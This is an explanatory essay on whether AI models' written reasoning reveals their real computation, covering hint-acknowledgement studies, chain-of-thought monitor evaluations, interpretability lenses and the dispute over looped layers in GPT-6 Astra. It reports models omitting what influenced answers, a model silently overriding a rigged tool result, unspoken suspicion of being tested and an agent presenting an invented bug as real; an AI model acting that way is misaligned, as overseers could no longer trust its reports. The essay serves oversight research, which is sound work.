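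Psychologists have found a similar fault in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why someone would make them, which is close to what Claude did with the sum.

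This is a good reply to the claim that a trustworthy mind must be able to report its own workings, but it is less helpful to a bank that has to justify refusing a loan. An employee's explanation may be unreliable too, but the bank can check it against records and the employee's past decisions, and one employee's bias doesn't affect millions of applications at once.

The comparison also suggests that written reasoning deserves more trust when the task can't be done without it. A shopper can pick a pair of stockings without reasoning in words, so her later explanation can only justify the choice. But most people couldn't multiply two six-digit numbers without writing down the intermediate figures. A model's chain of thought can be a justification or a necessary part of the computation. Copying a hinted answer takes hardly any computation, so the hint experiments mostly test reasoning that a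 model could do without. Low scores on them don't show that a model could plan a complicated fraud while writing about something else.

Researchers can test which role a chain of thought has by cutting it short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether the answer changes. Young cites earlier work on Claude models which found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. But harmful influences can affect an answer without long reasoning. Prejudice against an applicant's name could affect a loan decision within a single pass through the network and might never appear in the written reasons.

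### What a monitor can detect

A chain of thought can be useful without being complete, as long as it reveals enough about what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In each evaluation, another model, the monitor, had to predict some fact about the tested model's behaviour.

In some evaluations, the researchers changed the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to work out why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor looked for a property of the outcome, such as whether the model had cheated on a programming task.

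The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. If it catches 90% of the runs that used a hint and clears 80% of those that didn't, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they thought for longer. The main exception was Scruples, which tests whether models change their judgements to please the user. Monitors did very poorly on it, which agrees with Young's finding that models often fail to mention social pressure.

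Reinforcement learning had little effect in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, apart from some early improvement, though two runs can't show what much longer training would do. The researchers had reason to expect worse, because limits on length reward models for writing less, and a model might learn to avoid any line of thought that tends to end in a low score. But OpenAI says that reinforcement learning treats the chain of thought as a private space where the model isn't punished for what it writes, and that it favours text that helps to reach the answer.

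A model's size has a larger effect on how easily it can be monitored. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, then compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model using longer reasoning could match a larger one using shorter reasoning, and it was easier to monitor. The larger model can do more of the computation inside its layers before producing each token. Using the smaller model takes more computing power and sacrifices a little ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

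The researchers also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. This made monitoring easier, mostly because of what the model wrote in its new chain of thought. The benefit was smaller when the monitor could read only the model's answer.

OpenAI ran these tests mostly on its own models, none of which had the recurrent depth of GPT-6 Astra. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which is one reason researchers want to look inside the network instead of relying on what it writes.

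### Why one unit serves several concepts

Networks store more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition. As a result, trying to read a network by finding out what each unit stands for usually fails.

Suppose a network with two units represents "dog" as (1, 0), "bridge" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" as (−0.5, −0.87). These three directions are as far apart as possible. A later layer checks whether a concept is present by taking the dot product of the units' activations with the concept's direction and ignoring negative results.

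| Concepts present | Values of the two units | Dog | Bridge | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and bridge | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code works as long as only one or two concepts are present at a time, which is a reasonable assumption because most texts don't involve most concepts. But looking only at the first unit can't distinguish "bridge" from "tax", since its value is −0.5 for both. Real models encode concepts this way with thousands of units and far more concepts, so researchers have to look for directions rather than individual units.

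### A lens for unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a set of directions that correspond to words the model could say. They worked at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts by asking how a small change to the vector h at one layer and position t would alter the network's final vectors, there and at every later position t′. They average the effect over 1,000 texts:

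J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an internal vector by J, and then by the matrix that normally turns final vectors into token scores, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging across texts removes most of what is specific to any one text, so the list contains words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

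Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. These changes are much stronger evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept than finding a word that accompanies the answer.

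The lens also showed the intermediate results when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. A model that said it computed 21, then 42, then 49 would be right about the order. But the lens doesn't show how the network added 4 and 17 to get 21. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed the same kind of step when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

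The directions the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal vectors, and about 25 of them were active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set to a global workspace. In the neuroscience theory of that name, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

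Much of the other processing is useful, but the model apparently can't report it. In one test, the model continued a passage with fixed line lengths and broke the line in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. The network had used the line length in both cases, but the lens showed it as a number only when the question required one.

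A model's stated argument can also conflict with what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started a new answer for the model with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens right after the inserted choice, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. Someone reading only its argument for cheaper food would see no sign of the conflict.

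The lens misses a lot. It can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "dog", "man" and "bites" wouldn't show who bit whom. Readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful habit could become so well practised that it bypasses the directions the lens can read altogether.

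Outsiders have begun to examine the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the paper's researchers, who changed the report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither independently repeats the main experiments.

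### Translating vectors into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also at Anthropic, get whole sentences out of a network. They use two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an internal vector h and writes a description z of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the squared difference between the two:

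error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the rebuilt vector. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor will usually get the vector wrong. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors. Always guessing the average vector would score 0%.

That percentage overstates how complete the method is. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model was reading, and this alone recovered 30% to 40%. A description can therefore score well by repeating the context, even if it includes nothing about how the model uses it.

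The method helped explain a misleading answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to work out a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user would have assumed that the answer came from the tool. The method's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate tracing method also revealed signals for "ends with 91" while the model was still reading the problem, which supported this explanation.

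Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. The signs became more frequent when the researchers strengthened the relevant internal signal, but making the prompts more realistic never increased their frequency. Nobody can directly check what the model believed, but one would expect these changes if the descriptions reflected its beliefs.

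However, individual descriptions often include invented details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text, although the general theme is usually right. The researchers trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The verbalizer is also a language model with billions of weights, so it may add inferences of its own, and nobody can see which part of the vector a sentence came from. Because the verbalizer's own computation is unreadable too, using it to check another model leaves some of the original problem unsolved.

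The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each vector needs a description of about 500 tokens, so covering a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. Once J is known, the J-lens needs only a matrix multiplication per layer, which makes it far more suitable for routine monitoring.

### Teaching a model to report accurately

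A model's explanation can draw on the calculation it describes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had done a sum, its cache still held the keys and values from working out the answer. There is no known proof that a transformer cannot summarize this information accurately, and a summary is all a reader needs, since a complete account of billions of operations would be useless to them.

The differences between models also suggest that training matters. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged hints far more often than QwQ-32B, which is the same size. Nemotron-Nano-9B, which combines a transformer with a recurrent design, came ninth out of the 12 models, so its partly different architecture gave no obvious advantage. However, one hybrid is too few to draw conclusions about recurrent networks.

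Gurnee and colleagues tried a form of training that may help. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. This shows more honesty about actions, but it doesn't show that the model describes its computation accurately.

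If training rewards explanations for looking honest, a model could learn to write convincing explanations rather than accurate ones. Training therefore needs cases where the true cause of an answer is known. Hints planted in the prompt provide some, and traces of the model's internal computation may eventually provide others. Models' failure to report what influenced their answers therefore seems to be mainly a limit of training. Deployment adds another limit when an operator shows users the final answer but hides the chain of thought. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained to report known causes would also report unknown ones.

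## GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

In September 2026, reports suggested that OpenAI had begun to let a model, GPT-6 Astra, compute for longer before it writes anything down, to improve its performance. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which means it runs some of its layers several times for each token. Researchers call such a network a looped transformer.

### Running the same layers again

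As an invented example, take a network with 100 layers that runs layers 31 to 70 three times. Each token's vector goes up through layers 1 to 70, returns to layer 31, and passes through the block of 40 twice more before it continues to layer 100. It goes through 60 layers once and 40 layers three times:

60 + 3 × 40 = 180 layer-steps

The network can do 180 successive steps of computation before it writes a token, with the weights of only 100 layers. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method as a way to use less computing power per prompt, but this can be true only in comparison with a larger model that performs equally well. Looping increases computation, by 80% in this example, but it saves memory because a conventional network of the same depth would need weights for 180 layers.

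Repeating a layer usually helps less than adding a new one, because a new layer has its own weights and can store knowledge that the others lack. *The Specter Of Neuralese* compares looping to giving a mathematician more time on a problem, which helps, but less than giving the problem to someone with better training. The essay also includes an estimate that doubling depth with loops provides roughly an eighth of the gain from doubling the number of distinct layers. The estimate came from a language model, Claude Fable, not from an experiment.

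The layers in the loop also have to cope with their own output as input. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes an attempt in October 2026 to loop the middle layers of two finished Qwen models without retraining them. Plain repetition tends to confuse the later layers, so each of the K passes moved the vector x only part of the way towards the block's output g(x):

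x ← x + (1/K) · (g(x) − x)

Digisensus tried dozens of settings. None raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by more than chance would explain, and some lowered it. A second pass is least likely to add knowledge, so a test of long calculations might have shown better results. Still, the result suggests that a large model gains little from a loop unless it is trained to use one.

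### Why looping doesn't let a model keep track forever

The loop in the example sends results from layer 70 back to layer 31 only within a single token, so it does not provide the route that an ordinary transformer lacks. When the network starts on the next token, its first pass through layer 31 can use what the first pass computed for earlier tokens, but not what the third pass computed.

Mozer and colleagues argue that this rules out tracking a changing state indefinitely. In the shell game without shortcuts, every move takes at least one more layer. If a 100-layer network locates the ball after the first move by layer 20, it can follow the ball through move 81 at most. The loop raises that limit to move 161, and more passes would raise it further but not remove it.

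Looping is attractive to developers because it avoids the slow training of true recurrence. All the tokens of a training text can go through the first pass together, then through the second.

Some newer designs accept that drawback. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a network whose upper part, the decoder, receives the final vector it produced for the previous token. If the decoder had 20 layers, a text of a thousand tokens would contain a path of computation 20,000 layers long, although each token would pass through only 20. Zhang writes that the gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established".

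A detail of the cache can determine which of the two kinds of design a model has. Huginn, a looped model that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, has an option that saves memory by giving the cache fewer slots than passes. With ten passes and five slots, the sixth pass overwrites what the first one stored. The first pass at the next token then reads a result from the sixth pass at the previous token, so each token adds about five passes that must run in sequence. Over a thousand tokens, that makes some 5,000 passes in a row, though no token gets more than ten. The number of passes per token is therefore not enough to work out how long a model can compute without writing anything.

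### What has been reported and what OpenAI has said

The story began with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) dates to 1 September. The Information reported that the technique had improved Astra's performance, and that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. It added that OpenAI was making only limited use of the technique and that the chain of thought should stay legible. The Information's article compared the technique to Geiping's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

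Within a day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. OpenAI published a system card with the model on 3 September, but its description of Astra's data and training doesn't mention the architecture.

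| Question | What has been said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra run layers repeatedly? | The Information reported limited use. OpenAI staff said the company had kept it limited. | Which layers repeat, and how many times |
| How deep is the computation? | Pachocki put it within a factor of two of GPT-4. | GPT-4's own depth, and whether the figure covers one token or a whole text |
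| Could Astra run more passes? | Pachocki's statement covers only its present depth. | The largest number of passes it has had in training |
| Is its reasoning harder to monitor? | OpenAI says that it is. | How much of the change comes from looping |

Pachocki's statement is consistent with a substantial loop. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, which is a guess, a model with 180 or even 240 layer-steps would still fit it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that Astra uses three or four passes, but that is also a guess based on the same statement.

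OpenAI has been more open about the effect on monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists among its main findings that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and says it found no sign of Astra hiding long reasoning inside unrelated text. If Astra doesn't do this, a task that needs long reasoning still leaves a readable trace.

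In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's main way of checking whether its alignment methods work, and writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". One reason he gives is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes them harder to separate from the private reasoning that developers try not to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

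Looping is not on this list, and Pachocki had said before the essay that the decline did not depend on changes in architecture. But the last item describes an effect that looping would also have. A model that can do more before it writes a token needs to write less, whether because of better weights or extra passes. The list therefore doesn't rule out that looping contributed. Pachocki hopes that monitors that also read the network's internal activity will help, and he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

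### A setting that somebody could turn up

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, welcomed the information about Astra's depth but pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. A conventional network can't become ten times as deep after training, but the 100-layer network in the example could reach 1,820 layer-steps if its operator ran the block 44 times and the model could use the extra passes.

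Greenblatt asked whether Astra could run much deeper after a little fine-tuning, whether its ability to reason without text had risen faster than the trend, and whether the new design would make it natural to increase depth in later models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said he did not know if Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. Infobae reports that he worried OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously, which would make monitoring the chain of thought useless. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others feared mainly that competitors would copy the method and go further. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a claim from The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the method.

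OpenAI's defence is that a model's depth matters, not how the model reaches it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* largely agrees, and argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model without a loop. The looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, since repeated weights can do fewer different things. This is a good answer to objections to looping itself, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt. Adding layers takes memory and a new training run, which limits how quickly a company can do it, while adding passes might take only a change of settings.

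Small models give mixed evidence on how many passes are useful. Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, trained with an average of 32 passes and could use 64. But a research summary in the same essay reports that another group's ordinary looped models got worse somewhere between three and six passes and collapsed at nine. The largest looped model in the summary, with 20 billion weights, uses two passes. Claude Fable wrote the summary, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers. If extra passes soon stop helping, companies have little reason to add them. Nobody appears to have published a test on a model of Astra's size.

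Researchers also disagree about how much unwritten computation is dangerous. Fabien Roger once proposed that a model be counted as relying mainly on text if it can perform no more than 100,000 successive operations outside the text. By his estimate, one run of GPT-3 takes about 400, so it could loop 250 times within that limit. Geoffrey Irving thinks the limit is far too high. He has asked specialists in circuit complexity, who so far think a limit on depth has to be very low to achieve much. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". If he is right, a comparison with GPT-4 is not very reassuring, because GPT-4 may already have been too deep.

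### Astra without written reasoning

Greenblatt's question about the trend is the one outsiders can test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra mathematics problems and had it answer without first reasoning in text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves about half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score.

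A test posted on an internet forum was aimed more directly at step-by-step computation. A program generated random chains of arithmetic on a few variables. In a short invented example, a starts at 4 and b at 7, and the steps are to subtract a from b, add b to a, then set b to a minus 2. This gives b = 3, then a = 7, then b = 5. The real chains were much longer, and the model had to reply with only the final number. The tester told the models not to write out their reasoning and checked that each had used no reasoning tokens.

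Measured by the chain length each model could solve half the time, Astra handled chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4. The sample included only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's system blocked the requests.

The tester later noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long but simple chain without doing every step. Multiplication and division make some results more likely than others, which helps a model guess. Two new versions of the test removed this help. One used only swaps, and the other used addition, subtraction and an operation on individual bits, so that any final value was possible. Every model's score fell, and Astra's lead shrank to about threefold.

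The tester concluded that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to what a model can work out silently. That may be right, but the test doesn't contradict Pachocki's figure, because a chain four times as long doesn't necessarily need four times the depth. Tracking a series of swaps is the same problem as the shell game, for which Merrill and Sabharwal's small transformers needed only about five more layers each time the length doubled. At that rate, a chain four times as long would need about ten more layers. Astra might get these from a modest loop, or it might have learned better shortcuts and need no additional depth.

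The AISI result is open to both explanations too. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an analysis of open models in which each 1.3-fold increase in layers went with a doubling of the time horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, which is not far from AISI's figure. But the essay's author has little confidence in the exact number. Models with more layers usually also have more weights and better training, and looping layers should help less than adding new ones.

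Outsiders can't separate these causes. OpenAI could separate them by running Astra with different numbers of passes, or by training two smaller models in the same way, one with a loop and one without. It does not appear to have published either comparison. The forum test also can't show whether Astra has a shared cache like Huginn's. A model with a shared cache could in principle follow a chain of any length, but it might never have learned to, so a limited score doesn't rule out that design.

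### Looped models since September

As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have released the promised details of Astra's architecture, and no other leading developer appears to have announced a large model that uses the method. Researchers have continued to work on smaller models, mostly to get better performance from the same computing power.

In *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, Bai (November 2026) reports that looped models with up to 3 billion weights beat conventional models of the OLMo 3 design after training on 400 billion tokens. The smallest looped model, with about 113 million weights, generated text as fast as a network without loops. One version starts every pass from the token again and reads the keys and values that the preceding pass stored for earlier tokens, so it can generate text with one pass per token. The successive steps of the loop then appear to run across tokens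 instead of within each one. If so, counting passes per token would greatly underestimate the depth, as with Huginn's shared cache, though the purpose here is speed.

Titus (2026) claims in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, posted on 4 December, that looping takes very little training. He kept the weights of a finished Qwen 4 model frozen, looped 16 of its middle layers, and trained only a 22.8-megabyte add-on. The model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 48.3% to 66.7%. On two years of the AIME mathematics contest, which has 30 problems a year, it solved two more problems in one year and one more in the other (gains of 6.7 and 3.3 percentage points). The results are self-published, and nobody seems to have repeated them. If they hold up, anyone who has a model's weights can deepen it after release, and a safety rule that covers only how developers train new models would not cover the change.

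### Asking developers to report depth

Both sides of the Astra dispute had agreed on a procedure a year earlier. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki and researchers from Redwood helped write the 2025 paper by Korbak's group. That paper asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI published such results for Astra but has not published enough about the design to explain them.

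Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) would fill that gap. It asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes they never release. A company could state the depth as a multiple of an open model's, which would reveal little about its design. Outside evaluators could verify the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture, as long as employees had a way to report false statements to the evaluators.

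Redwood also wants companies to measure how much each new method improves a model's ability without written reasoning, compared with its overall ability. This would reveal methods that mainly improve silent reasoning, whatever the model's depth. Outside experts would review the evidence about every six months, and each company would publish a policy on how it trades monitorability against performance. Redwood concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property.

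These measures would settle much of the argument about Astra, but a depth figure for the model as it runs today would not show how far Greenblatt's dial, the number of passes, can be turned up. Companies would also have to disclose the largest number of passes that a model can use well, and whether results can be passed from late passes at one token to early passes at the next. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, already requires companies to send the AI Office a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards. As TNW notes, the report must include samples of inputs and outputs, which tell a reader less when more of the reasoning happens inside the model.

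*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) described readable reasoning as a piece of luck. Nobody designed transformers to be open to inspection, so a developer who changes the design to improve performance can lose the readable reasoning without meaning to hide anything.

But the loss doesn't necessarily follow from the architecture. A model that loops only a few times still does its long reasoning in the text, and OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to other causes, which would also affect a conventional transformer. The number of layers is set when a model is designed, and a looped model has to be trained to make use of extra passes. Once it has been, the operator decides how many to run.
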